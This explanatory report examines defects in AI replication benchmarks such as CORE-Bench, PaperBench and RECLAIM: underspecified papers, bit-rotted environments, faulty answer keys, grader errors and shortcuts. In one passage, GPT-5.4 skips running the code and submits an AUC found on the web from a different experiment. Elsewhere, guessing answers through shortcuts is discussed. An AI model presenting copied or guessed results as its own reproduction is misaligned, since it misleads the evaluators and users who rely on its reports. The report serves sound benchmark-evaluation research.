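# Underspecified papers, broken environments and unreproducible targets in replication benchmarks

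## What is a replication benchmark, and how can its tasks be defective?

A replication benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to reproduce results from published research papers and is scored on how far it succeeds. The agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. This lets the agent install software, write and run code, read the output and try again without human help. Many of the papers come from machine learning, but some benchmarks also include papers from medicine and the social sciences.

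The results were all produced on a computer, so nobody has to recruit patients again or repeat a survey. AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* contrasts this work with full replication, which can involve repeating experiments on human subjects and is a much larger job. Some researchers write "reproduce" where others write "replicate", but the choice of word matters less than what the agent has to start from.

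### Rerunning and reimplementing

An agent that has the authors' code can rerun it by installing the required packages, working out which script produces the result, running that script and finding the right number in the output. An agent without the code has to reimplement the method by reading the paper, writing the software from the description, running the experiments and comparing its results with the reported ones. Rerunning mostly tests whether the agent can get someone else's software to work. Reimplementing also tests whether the agent has understood the paper, and it depends far more on how much detail the paper gives.

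*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can rerun a paper's code. It has 45 test tasks and another 45 for developing agents. Each task comes from a capsule, a bundle of a paper's code, data and software dependencies on the website Code Ocean. The agent must answer questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy or the label of a line in a plot. At the Hard level, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file, but no run instructions and no Dockerfile (a file that a computer uses to rebuild the software setup).

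*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reimplement 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent may not look at the authors' code. It must build each codebase from scratch, with one script that regenerates the results on a fresh machine. A language model then grades the work against rubrics with a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail items.

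The newest of the three, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds of work. It takes 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference, and sets one result from each for the agent to recover. The agent may use whatever the authors released. For 34 papers, that includes code, data and trained model weights. For another 33, the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model. The last 33 have no code, so the agent has to reimplement the method.

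These designs reflect a disagreement about which papers belong in a benchmark. Siegel and colleagues started from 5,090 capsules and kept 90. They required, among other things, that the code run in under 45 minutes, that its results vary little between runs, and that it work on their own machines as well as on Code Ocean. They saw no need to include papers whose code does not reproduce their results, since they wanted to measure agents and not the literature. Salunkhe and colleagues object that a benchmark made only of papers with working code cannot show what happens on the others. Both positions are reasonable. A strict filter leaves fewer broken tasks but a less typical sample of research, while a looser one comes closer to the conditions a researcher meets but makes it harder to say why an agent failed.

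### The four parts of a task

Every task in a replication benchmark has a paper, an environment, a target and a grader. A task defect is a fault in any of these that makes the score inaccurately reflect what the agent did. Tangled dependencies and a badly organised results folder make a task hard but not defective, because a patient expert can get through them and the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can too.

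The agent learns what the authors did from the paper and anything released with it. The typical defect in these sources is underspecification, meaning missing or ambiguous information that leaves several reasonable readings open. For seven RECLAIM papers, for example, a configuration file or model description in the release gives a different setting from the one in the paper. An agent that has the code can often look up a detail missing from the paper, such as a learning rate, but an agent that must reimplement the work cannot, so Starace and colleagues give it an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors. Task writers can also introduce underspecification. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of CORE-Bench Hard, cites a question that asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which dataset.

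The environment consists of the software, data, hardware, network access and time limits within which the agent works. PaperBench agents had one graphics processor and up to twelve hours per paper in the original experiments, while a RECLAIM agent has a fixed grant of processor hours on a shared cluster. Environments break, often through bit rot, the gradual failure of unchanged code as the packages, links and platforms it depends on change or vanish. One CORE-Bench task required the agent to download a dataset from a web address that was no longer live. Installing awkward software is part of the test at CORE-Bench's Hard level, so an old package alone does not make a task defective, but a dataset that nobody can obtain does.

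The target is the particular result that the agent has to recover, and the ground truth is the answer that the grader treats as correct, which may differ from the number in the paper. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times by hand and took their answers from those runs, because they wanted to know whether an agent could run the code, not whether the paper reported its output correctly. RECLAIM uses the reported value. One of its papers proposes a way to tune the prompts of image-and-text models without computing gradients, and the agent has to run its own experiment and match the reported accuracy of 79.42% on a standard image dataset, within a set tolerance. A benchmark that uses reported values inherits any errors in them. A benchmark like CORE-Bench is instead vulnerable to mistakes by the people who record the answers. In one CORE-Bench question, the agent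 had to give the highest value on a plot's vertical axis, but the answer key contained the lowest.

A target can also be unreproducible even when it was recorded accurately. For another CORE-Bench task, three runs of the script during construction gave the same answer. After several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that its answer could change between runs.

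The grader decides whether the agent's result counts, and its defect is the grading error, a wrong verdict on the work in front of it. CORE-Bench uses a script. For a numerical answer the script checks whether the number falls inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one further run of the same code should land. With a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s over n manual runs, the interval is

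x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. For three runs t is about 4.30, so the interval reaches almost five standard deviations to either side of the mean, which is generous to a noisy result. But only 17 of the 181 questions in the development and test sets together have answers that vary from run to run. For a number that never varies, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. That leaves no room even for rounding. In one task an accuracy appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure; the answer key followed the figure, and an agent that reported the fuller number from the text file was wrong according to the script.

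PaperBench and RECLAIM need graders that can read code and logs, because that is what their agents submit. In PaperBench, a language model marks each item in a tree-shaped rubric as passed or failed, and weighted averages up the tree give the paper's overall score. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that this judge is less accurate than a human expert and can grade the same submission differently each time. RECLAIM's grader traces every number in the agent's report back to the run that produced it, because the agent has the paper and could have copied a matching number from it.

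The division into four parts is a convenience, and some defects fit more than one. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to read a value off a curve, and the value differed between Python 3.12 with current libraries and the Python 3.6 used in the original runs. One can treat this as a broken environment and supply Python 3.6, or treat it as a bad target and accept both values. The choice depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test recovering old software or only reproducing the result.

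### Errors in both directions

The dead link, the wrong answer key and the rounding error all lower an agent's score, either by denying credit for correct work or by making the task impossible. Other defects give credit for work that the agent did not do. In one CORE-Bench question, the agent had to report the label of the blue line in the final plot. The question had a shortcut, which is a way to get the right answer without reproducing the result. The plotting library matplotlib assigns its default colours in a fixed order, so an agent could guess the label without running the paper's code.

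Scores record only passes and failures, so finding either kind of error requires reading the log of what the agent did. For each run, Nadgir and colleagues judged whether the agent had reproduced the paper's code correctly and whether it had then computed the answer correctly, and compared both judgements with the grade. A failing grade when both steps were correct suggests a fault in the question, the ground truth or the grader, while a passing grade on an answer that the agent guessed, or copied from a file already in the capsule, suggests that the task allows a shortcut.

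The two kinds of error may offset each other, leaving the total score about right by accident while individual tasks are still scored wrongly. They also affect agents unequally. An agent that runs every script in full gains nothing from a shortcut and loses whenever the answer key is wrong, so an agent that guesses readily may outscore it. Repairs can also replace one error with the other. A wider tolerance stops the grader from failing a correct answer over its last decimal place, but if it is too wide, the grader accepts a number from the wrong experiment.

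How much harm a single defect does depends on the scoring rule. A CORE-Bench task has between one and eight questions, and the agent passes only if it answers all of them correctly, so one faulty question is enough to fail an agent that gets everything else right. The rule is useful because Siegel and colleagues gave every task at least one question that they thought no agent could guess, so guessing the other answers isn't enough to pass. In PaperBench, the agent loses only the weight of the faulty rubric item. This does less damage but is harder to notice, since a paper's rubric can have well over a thousand items.

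### What people take the scores to mean

Siegel and colleagues imagine practical uses for these benchmarks, with authors checking their own work before publication and journal editors checking submissions. Shortcuts are the greater danger in these uses, because an editor needs to know that the agent ran the code, and a right answer taken from an old results file doesn't show that.

People also use the scores to argue about whether AI systems can do research. Siegel and colleagues call the ability to reproduce existing work the first step towards agents that do new work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, includes CORE-Bench in its evidence of AI progress on coding and research, and explains that reproducing existing research is a prerequisite for conducting original research. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks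 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out the dangerous capabilities these companies watch for. The relevant capability is autonomous research on AI, which could cause more powerful systems to be developed faster than anyone can assess them.

Errors in either direction undermine that purpose. Shortcuts in a benchmark would make agents look closer to autonomous research than they are, and impossible tasks would make them look further away. The second error is easy to miss because it looks like a limit on the agents' ability. When scores stop rising well short of 100%, the agents may have reached that limit, or they may have passed every task that can be passed. The score alone is not enough to tell which. Kapoor (2025) reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that CORE-Bench's developers settled the question for their benchmark in December 2025, partly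 by correcting grades by hand.

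## What do machine learning papers leave out, and how do benchmarks fill the gaps?

No machine learning paper describes everything its code did. Most omissions are harmless, because any competent reader would write much the same code to load a file or save a plot. An omission causes harm when the missing detail changes the result and competent readers would fill it in differently. An agent that reimplements the method must guess these details, work them out by experiment or learn them from someone who knows.

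### The usual omissions

Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Researchers often choose these values with a grid search, which tries every combination from a list. If the paper mentions the search but gives neither the list nor the winning values, a reader doesn't know which settings the researchers used.

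Preprocessing is whatever happens to the data before it reaches the model. For example, one item in a PaperBench rubric requires the agent's code to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, so that each reward falls into one of 32 bins. Someone who knew only that there were 32 bins could just as well have spread them over another range or put an equal number of rewards in each.

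A paper can name a dataset without saying which version or which part of it was used. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines how fully twelve well-known benchmark papers describe their own evaluations. One practice it describes is silent subsetting, in which researchers test a model on part of a benchmark and report the score without saying which part. They usually do this to save money. Running one model on all 2,294 software problems in SWE-bench, for example, can cost thousands of dollars.

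The stopping rule determines when training ends or, in a test of an agent, when the agent must stop. Suppose two researchers each train the same network for 100 passes through the data. One keeps the final network, while the other goes back to the earlier version that did best on held-out data. If the paper mentions only the 100 passes, both researchers have followed it.

The evaluation protocol is the procedure that turns a trained model into a reported number. The SWE-bench paper reports greedy decoding, in which a language model always picks the most probable next word fragment, and one generated solution per problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no seed, no evaluation date and no name for the software that ran the open model. The date matters because companies sometimes release a new model under an existing name without announcing the change.

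Results can vary a great deal between runs and between seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. In PaperBench, one agent attempted the same paper three times and scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Reporting only the 68% would mislead readers about a typical run, so they need to know how many runs there were and how the scores were combined.

Compute means the hardware and running time used to produce a result. If a paper doesn't report it, someone rebuilding the experiment can't tell whether it should take an hour or a week, or whether a run with less compute is still the same experiment. None of the eight papers on agent benchmarks in the audit disclosed what it cost to run the models.

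Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored each paper from 0 to 1 on up to five kinds of disclosure and averaged the results. The average was 0.38 for the eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks. These figures are rough. One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, working from the abstract and code repository for two papers whose full text failed to load. Some low marks are also debatable. For example, the SWE-bench paper got zero for its description of the scaffold, although it tested language models directly, without one. Still, anyone repeating the evaluations would run into the omissions. The audit began when Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to find out why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not say which report to cite.

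### How the guesses multiply

A single missing detail is often manageable, since an agent can try the likely values. Several at once are much worse, because the options multiply. Take a paper on image classification that leaves five choices unstated, each with three plausible options:

- whether the learning rate stays constant, falls in steps or falls smoothly
- whether the code crops each image at the centre, crops it at random or shrinks the whole image
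- whether the authors held out 10% of the training data, 20% or none
- whether they kept the last version of the network, the best one or an average of several
- whether the reported accuracy comes from one run, the mean of five or the best of five

That makes 3⁵ = 243 versions of the experiment, all compatible with the paper. Suppose that three of them give the published number. An agent that picks one version at random then has a chance of 3/243, or about 1.2%. If a version takes an hour to run and the agent has twelve hours, it can try twelve versions, and its chance of including at least one of the three is

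1 − (231 × 230 × 229) / (243 × 242 × 241) ≈ 14%.

If the authors settle three of the five choices, only 3² = 9 versions remain, and the agent can run them all with time to spare.

Real cases are usually easier than this. The options are rarely equally likely, an experienced researcher knows the conventions of the field, and many choices barely change the result, so more than three versions may fall within the tolerance. However, an agent that runs nine versions and reports the one closest to the published number has used that number to choose its method, so the match is weaker evidence that the agent has found what the authors did. With enough versions and a wide enough tolerance, one will match by luck.

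### One researcher and 255 papers

The best-known evidence on how well people can reimplement papers comes from Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to implement the methods of 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code, in many cases for a software library he was writing. He succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%).

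His standard for success was fairly lenient. At least 75% of a paper's claims had to hold up in his own code. If a paper reported a speed-up of 700 times, 300 times was good enough because it was the same order of magnitude. If a paper ranked its method against others, about 90% of the new method's rankings had to match his results. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of those in the paper. Some of the papers he counted as reproduced would have failed a benchmark that requires one particular figure within a narrow tolerance.

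Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, tested each one separately for a link with successful reproduction, and found ten statistically significant links. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 26 tests, but most of the ten were far too strong to be due to chance. Papers were more likely to be reproduced if they specified their hyperparameters or had more tables, and less likely if they had more equations per page or concentrated on theory. He never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one. Papers with detailed pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm in something between prose and code, were about as likely to be reproduced as papers with none. Papers that gave only a terse list of steps, with the details elsewhere, were less likely to be reproduced.

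Readability had the strongest link to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. However, a paper with missing details naturally takes more readings, so the measure partly records the difficulty it is supposed to predict. The least readable papers were also about three to six pages shorter than the others, and Raff suspected that page limits had forced out technical details. Whether a paper's code had been released made no significant difference to his success, but he did not look at the released code.

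Raff's most relevant result for benchmarks concerns authors' replies to his questions. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. His figures imply that he also reproduced 139 (68%) of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact. The papers he asked about were presumably harder than average, yet when he got answers he did better on them than on the rest. The content of the answers may not explain the whole gap, since, as Raff points out, a reply can also encourage the person doing the work. But his 4% success rate without replies suggests that many of these papers lacked something he could not supply himself.

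He did not record the reason for each failure. Looking back, he named ambiguous notation, steps missing from the description, equations whose derivatives the authors had not worked out, and small unstated settings that mattered a great deal. He rarely suspected that the published results were false.

The 63.5% figure doesn't predict what a current agent would achieve, because it comes from one person working on topics that interested him, before language models could write usable research code. An agent can read a paper fifty times in an afternoon, so some of his obstacles have shrunk, but rereading won't supply a fact that the paper leaves out.

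### When the paper and the code disagree

The authors' code is the obvious place to look for a fact missing from a paper, but the two do not always match. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects mismatches that meaningfully change the method and sorts them into three types: differences, where the code does something other than what the paper describes; paper omissions, where the code contains an important component that the paper never mentions; and code omissions, where the code lacks a step that the paper describes.

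They found cases in two places. One was GitHub, a website where programmers share code and users report problems with it. The other was a set of published reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce someone else's paper. After filtering by language models and by hand, they had 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers, of which 51 were differences, 29 were paper omissions and 12 were code omissions. Some examples show how much can hide behind a sentence or a formula:

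| Type | In the paper | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | A model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that are correct | Confidence is 1 if any sampled answer is correct, and otherwise 0 |
| Difference | A penalty applies to negative values of a quantity | The penalty applies to positive values |
| Paper omission | A three-layer network, with no mention of batch normalisation | Batch normalisation, which rescales the data between layers, after the first two layers |
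| Code omission | Each machine makes several training updates before it shares its results | Each machine makes one update |

The problems differed between the two sources. On GitHub, where people mostly work with the released code, 71% of the cases were differences. In the reproduction reports, half were paper omissions. Someone who runs the code may never notice a detail missing from the paper, but someone trying to match the reported results has to find it.

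It is harder to say how common such conflicts are. Baumgärtner and Gurevych started from reported problems, so their 92 cases cannot give a rate for machine learning papers in general. For 20 of the papers, they also checked by hand further discrepancies proposed by three language models. Including the cases already known, these papers had 129 discrepancies, or more than six each. The average for all papers may well be lower, because these 20 were in the dataset only after somebody had found a fault in them. However, the count leaves out ordinary bugs and any default setting that a user can change to match the paper, both of which can cause problems for an agent. The count is also likely to be incomplete, since the best of 22 models released up to February 2026 found only 46.7% of the 92 known cases when given both the paper and the code. Paper omissions were the hardest type to spot. Some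 of the repositories are reimplementations by other people, so not all the conflicts come from the original authors' code.

When a paper and its code conflict, it is unclear which one a benchmark should treat as correct. The published number normally comes from the code, but PaperBench forbids its agents to look at the original code and tells its judge to treat the paper as the standard for a correct implementation. An agent that builds the penalty exactly as the formula defines it would earn credit for its code but might miss the published result, because that result came from a different implementation. Using the code as the standard would not solve the problem either. Starace and colleagues found that the original codebases were often incomplete or buggy, and do not expect them to earn full marks on the rubrics. Someone who knows what was actually run therefore has to decide which version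 is correct.

### How PaperBench fills the gaps

PaperBench brings in a paper's author before any agent starts work. Starace and colleagues first removed papers that would have been hard to repair. They used the language model GPT-4o to screen out conference papers that required several connected machines, new data from human participants or closed models such as GPT-4, and those without enough detail for a reader to rebuild the results. They then picked at random from the remaining papers that the conference had selected for special presentation, read them for problems that GPT-4o had missed, and wrote to 42 authors to get the 20 they needed.

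This procedure selects for cooperative authors, and in Raff's study, authors' willingness to answer questions correlated with successful reproduction more strongly than almost any other factor. PaperBench's papers are therefore probably better specified than the average conference paper, even before anyone clarifies them.

For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the paper's authors, working under a formal agreement, then checked it and answered questions about the methods and results, often over several more rounds. The whole process took several weeks per paper. It produced three documents:

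- The rubric lists what a complete replication must contain and how much each part counts.
- The addendum collects the author's clarifications and declares some parts of the paper out of scope. The agent receives it along with the paper, and so does the judge.
- The judge-only addendum, which exists only for papers that need it, holds reference information that helps the judge to grade correctly. The agent never receives it.

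The addenda are split because some information useful for grading would give away the work. A judge can check an implementation more reliably against a reference, but an agent with the same reference could copy it.

The simplest remedy for a gap that is impossible or too expensive to fill is to declare that part of the paper out of scope. The general instructions to agents already exclude any experiment that appears only in a paper's appendix. An experiment described in the main text still counts, even if details such as a long formula or the wording of a prompt are only in the appendix. The addendum can exclude further parts of a particular paper. These exclusions keep impossible items out of the score, but they also mean that less of the paper is tested.

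The kinds of items in the rubric also make grading less sensitive to unstated choices. Some items concern the code, such as the one about the 32 bins. Others concern whether an experiment ran, for example whether the agent evaluated a forecasting method on every combination of model, dataset and training setup in one of the paper's tables. A third kind concerns results, but need not require an exact figure. One such item is whether removing a certain term from the forecasting method lowers its average accuracy score in every setup. An agent that guessed a slightly different learning rate could miss every number in the table and still find that the term helps. The instructions require results to follow the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin. In the example with 243 versions, far more than three would probably pass such a test.

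### Working towards a hidden rubric

The agent receives the addendum but not the rubric, which Starace and colleagues withhold so that the agent cannot tailor its work to the grading criteria. This is reasonable because the rubric lists several hundred requirements, many of which name the exact component to build. It would give the agent a plan for the project, and making that plan is a large part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

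Because the rubric is hidden, the agent also has to guess which parts of the paper count and for how much. It is told that partial credit is weighted by importance to the paper's main contributions, and is advised to set its own priorities because it may not have time for everything. Careful readers can disagree about what those contributions are. If one branch of the rubric carries half the total weight, an agent that leaves it until last and runs out of time before starting it cannot score above 50%.

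The rubrics also differ in ways that a reader of the papers could hardly predict. For a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 individual items check whether an experiment ran. For a paper on predicting what a language model will forget, 872 of 921 items concern the code. These counts don't show how much each kind of item contributes to the score, because weights apply at each level of the tree, but the contrast shows how much depends on the people who drew up the rubric. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. An agent that interprets a paper differently may therefore lose marks for work that would have earned them under another rubric.

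This is a milder problem than a missing hyperparameter, because any researcher replicating a paper has to decide what matters in it, and the abstract and main tables are a reasonable guide. One could measure the effect by showing only some agents the rubric's top-level branches and their weights. A large difference in score would mean that the benchmark partly tests how well an agent can predict one particular rubric.

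### Do clarifications make the task too easy?

Addenda are meant to make grading fair. If a paper omits a fact that the agent has no way to discover, its failure is not evidence of inability, and it may pass only by a lucky guess. Raff's correspondence suggests that good answers can make a hopeless paper feasible to replicate. PaperBench also gave the addenda to the human participants who attempted some of the same papers, which keeps the comparison between people and agents fair.

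The argument against addenda is that researchers who replicate a paper don't start with a list of clarifications. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, observe that replication usually reveals underspecified details, and that resolving them takes the same hypothesis-driven exploration as open-ended research. They have built a large collection of replication tasks for training AI systems on that basis. If they are right, an addendum removes some of the most research-like work and leaves a task that is more plain engineering. The agent doesn't even have to notice that something is missing, whereas Raff had to find each gap himself before he could write to anyone about it.

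Both arguments are sound, but which one applies depends on whether the agent could find the missing detail with the evidence and time it has. Batch normalisation is a good candidate for leaving out of an addendum. An agent whose network trains badly can suspect that a layer is missing, add it, and check whether several of the paper's results improve together. That is ordinary research skill, and an addendum that mentions the layer would leave that skill untested. But a good researcher has no reason to try reversing the penalty, because the formula in the paper is clear and sensible. An agent that found the reversal by brute force would have shown persistence more than understanding. An agent also has no good way to find an unstated subset of the data when there are thousands of possible subsets and no clue to the right one. The author should supply details like these, or the benchmark should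 drop the results that depend on them.

PaperBench's addenda do not explicitly separate the gaps an agent could fill itself from those only the paper's author could fill, and the distinction would often be hard to make. Whether an agent can recover a missing detail depends on how long each run takes, how many other gaps the paper has and how capable the agent is. An agent with more time and a bigger budget may now be able to find a detail that only the author could have supplied in 2025.

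The right amount of help also depends on what the score is for. A benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a clear description into working experiments should clarify the paper as much as possible. There is more reason to leave the recoverable gaps open when the score is meant to show how close agents are to doing research without human help, which is how AI companies use PaperBench in their safety frameworks. An agent that does well with an author's clarifications has shown that it can do the work after someone who knows the answers has filled the gaps in the paper.

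## Why do task environments break, and when is that the agent's problem?

Even when a paper describes its method in full and comes with correct code, the code may fail on another machine a year later. Research software is prone to bit rot because it depends on things its authors don't control, such as the packages it imports, the servers that hold its data and the type of processor it runs on. An agent that reruns released code meets this problem before it can reproduce the paper's result. An agent that reimplements the method can choose current packages, but it still needs the data and a machine that can run the experiment.

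### How working code stops working

The simplest failure is a dead link. Many scripts download a dataset or a trained model the first time they run, and they stop if the file has moved. Packages can also disappear when their maintainers withdraw them or an archive stops offering them for newer versions of the language. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' experiments, an R script needed the package oglmx, which was not available for the installed version of R. The fix was to remove the package, because the result in question did not depend on it.

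Sometimes the authors never declared a package at all. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, describe an R script that uses dplyr functions without loading the package. Such a script works for an author who already has dplyr loaded in an open session, but fails in a new one.

A dependency conflict arises when two packages need different versions of a third. If the authors did not record version numbers, an installer usually fetches the newest version of everything, which may be a combination nobody has tested. *HerAgent* (2026), which presents a tool for setting up software repositories, attributes 45.6% of setup failures to incomplete dependencies and 17.5% to conflicts.

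New versions can also remove or change a function. Version 2 of pandas, a Python library for tables of data, no longer has the "append" function that older scripts use to add rows, so those scripts stop with an error. Version problems are harder to notice when they cause no error. In one RECLAIM run, incompatible versions of the robot simulator robosuite and the physics engine mujoco ruined a converted dataset without any warning. The agent trained on the bad data and didn't find the cause until round 233, and the problem took up the rest of its budget.

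A package may also have no ready-made build for a particular type of processor. RECLAIM's agents work on Nvidia GH200 nodes, whose main processors use the aarch64 instruction set, while most servers use x86. Each package needs an aarch64 build, or the agent has to compile it from source. Salunkhe and colleagues give build and dependency problems as the main cause of failure in 24 of 400 runs. MiniMax-M2.7 accounts for 11 of the 24. Eight of those 11 failures were on papers that had released everything, and five of the eight were due to missing aarch64 builds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got further when the same builds were missing. On one paper it compiled mmcv, a computer vision library, from source. On another it wrote its own substitute for the missing package and checked it on a single example, and the grader disqualified the run.

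Authors also hard-code file paths from their own computers. A script that reads from a folder in its author's home directory fails wherever that folder doesn't exist. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent didn't have permission to use the folders named in the script, so it redirected the input and output to its own working folder and ran the original script from there.

Time limits and access controls can stop an agent even when all the software works. Alizadeh and colleagues list packages that need Stata, a commercial statistics program that the agent's machine lacked. Some data sits behind a payment page, a sign-up form or a request for permission. A researcher can often get through these in a few days, but an agent usually can't. Salunkhe and colleagues count such data as unavailable.

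*ResearchEnvBench* (2026), a benchmark on setting up research code, describes environments in which the packages install and mostly import correctly, but the repository's training or evaluation script still fails. Even a minimal run on a CPU succeeded on only 51.7% to 58.6% of the repositories where it applied, depending on the agent. The failures often involve compiled extensions, such as mmcv's, that cause errors only when the experiment calls them.

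### One crash, six attempts

Capsule 0851068 in CORE-Bench shows how differently agents can respond to the same kind of obstacle. The agent has to run a classifier written with the library PyTorch and report its AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes. The script starts 16 worker processes to load data in parallel, and they exchange data through Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on one machine. Each socket's address is a file path, which Linux limits to 108 bytes. The agent's workspace was so many folders deep that the path exceeded this limit, and the data loader crashed.

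Setting the number of workers to zero fixes the problem. The main program then loads the data itself and needs no sockets. This may take longer, but the calculation is the same.

Nadgir and colleagues compare six attempts, one for each pairing of a model with a scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both ran in CORE-Agent, which comes from CORE-Bench's developers, and in OpenCode, which is open source. Each also ran in its own company's scaffold, Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.6.

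| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Failed: found an empty data folder and submitted a number from the web | Passed: repaired the links to the data and set the workers to zero before any crash |
| Codex CLI or Claude Code | Passed: diagnosed the crash and set the workers to zero | Failed: made the same repair and computed the right AUC, but ran out of time before submitting it |
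| OpenCode | Passed: same repair | Passed: same repair, in the shortest run of the six |

The two CORE-Agent runs had an extra problem. The data folder looked empty because its links pointed to another run's directory. Opus 4.6 deleted the links and made new ones. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition. If it had found the right AUC, it would have passed without running anything.

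The long path and the broken links came from the way the later test setup arranged its files, not from the paper, since the capsule had already run on the developers' machines. Four of the six runs still got past these problems, and a fifth had the correct answer when its time ran out, so the capsule is hard but repairable.

### How often agents get stuck, and how often people do

Nadgir and colleagues also counted obstacles in an experiment in which five of the team tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. They made 50 attempts of up to three hours each, half with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and half without generative AI.

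The logs of the 25 agent sessions contain 122 obstacles, almost five per session. Of these, 74 came up during setup, 40 while the code was running and 8 while the agent was extracting or reporting the result. To reproduce one paper, the agent had to rebuild an old set of Python packages before it could load the released test data. For another, it had to go back to R 4.0.3 after newer versions repeatedly failed.

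A separate comparison with the unaided sessions covers 114 obstacles for the agent and 60 for the people. The agent left 2 of its obstacles unresolved (about 2%) and resolved the rest at least partly, while the people left 11 of theirs unresolved (about 18%). In 39 cases, the agent and a person met the same category of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11 of these, the person in 6, and the other 22 were ties.

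The agent met more obstacles, but not necessarily because it was clumsier. It works through a text terminal and logs everything, and about half of the categories that only the agent met on a given paper concerned its tools or environment, such as a missing PDF reader or a slow installation that it mistook for a frozen one. The count also depends heavily on who counts. A language model helped find the 122 obstacles in the logs, whereas the people who sat through the same sessions noted only 30 substantive ones, 10 of which needed human help. The sample is also small and includes only papers with public code and data. The evidence suggests that a 2026 agent gets through most ordinary setup problems at least as well as a trained data scientist, but it doesn't show whether the agent can get through the problems that Nadgir and colleagues screened out.

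One case needed a human decision more than a technical fix. The agent worked out that training all 40 models behind a result would take more than ten days, and stopped to ask what to do. The researcher and the agent agreed to use models that were already trained, but in an ordinary benchmark the agent would have nobody to ask.

### The test setup is part of the environment

The agent's environment also includes its scaffold and the test harness, the software that copies in files, enforces limits and collects answers. Both change over time, just as packages do. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with version 0.122 of the Codex CLI scaffold than with version 0.130.0. With the newer version, it issued about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text, which suggests that it was stopping too early. Someone comparing the two scores without the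 version numbers might have concluded that the model had got worse.

Time limits differed as well. Nadgir and colleagues gave agents in Codex CLI, Claude Code and OpenCode 45 minutes per task, but gave CORE-Agent five hours. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had allowed agents two hours and capped each capsule's own running time at 45 minutes. On similar hardware, a capsule that takes 40 minutes to run would leave an agent with a 45-minute limit only five minutes for everything else. But a long nominal running time does not always make an agent fail. In a companion set of tasks from other fields, one task takes about 50 minutes to run, yet two Codex CLI agents passed every task in the set. They may have run only the part of the code that they needed.

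Most agents that run out of time are stuck rather than waiting for a slow process. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures across the four scaffolds, and 17 of them were timeouts. In 14 of the 17, the agent had used up its time on repairs that did not work. In the other three, a process was slow, and all three were in runs with the 45-minute limit. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the developers first run the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they should need, then choose limits that do not affect the scores. A limit set this way still stops a stuck agent but is much less likely to fail one that is making progress.

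### Hard or impossible?

CORE-Bench Hard makes its environments difficult on purpose by withholding the Dockerfile, which agents receive at the Medium level along with instructions for using it. In 2024, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 58% of the Medium tasks and 21% of the Hard ones, although the papers and questions were the same. Installation doesn't explain the whole gap, because at the Hard level the agent also has to find the right command. But agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they reached their spending limit. Raising that limit from $4 to $10 per task improved accuracy on the development tasks only from 26% to 31%. Later agents passed nearly all the tasks, so the earlier failures were not good evidence that the environments were impossible.

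*SetupX* (2026) classifies failures differently for tools that install software automatically. It separates setup failures from failures caused by bugs in the repository, and holds the tool responsible only for setup failures. This doesn't show whether a task is possible, because a setup failure can be permanent if the program needs a licence that nobody will supply, while a bug in the repository may take one line to fix.

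A better rule is to call a task defective only if no permitted action could fix its environment. By this rule, the overlong socket path and the folders named in a script are part of the test, but a dataset that nobody can obtain makes the task defective.

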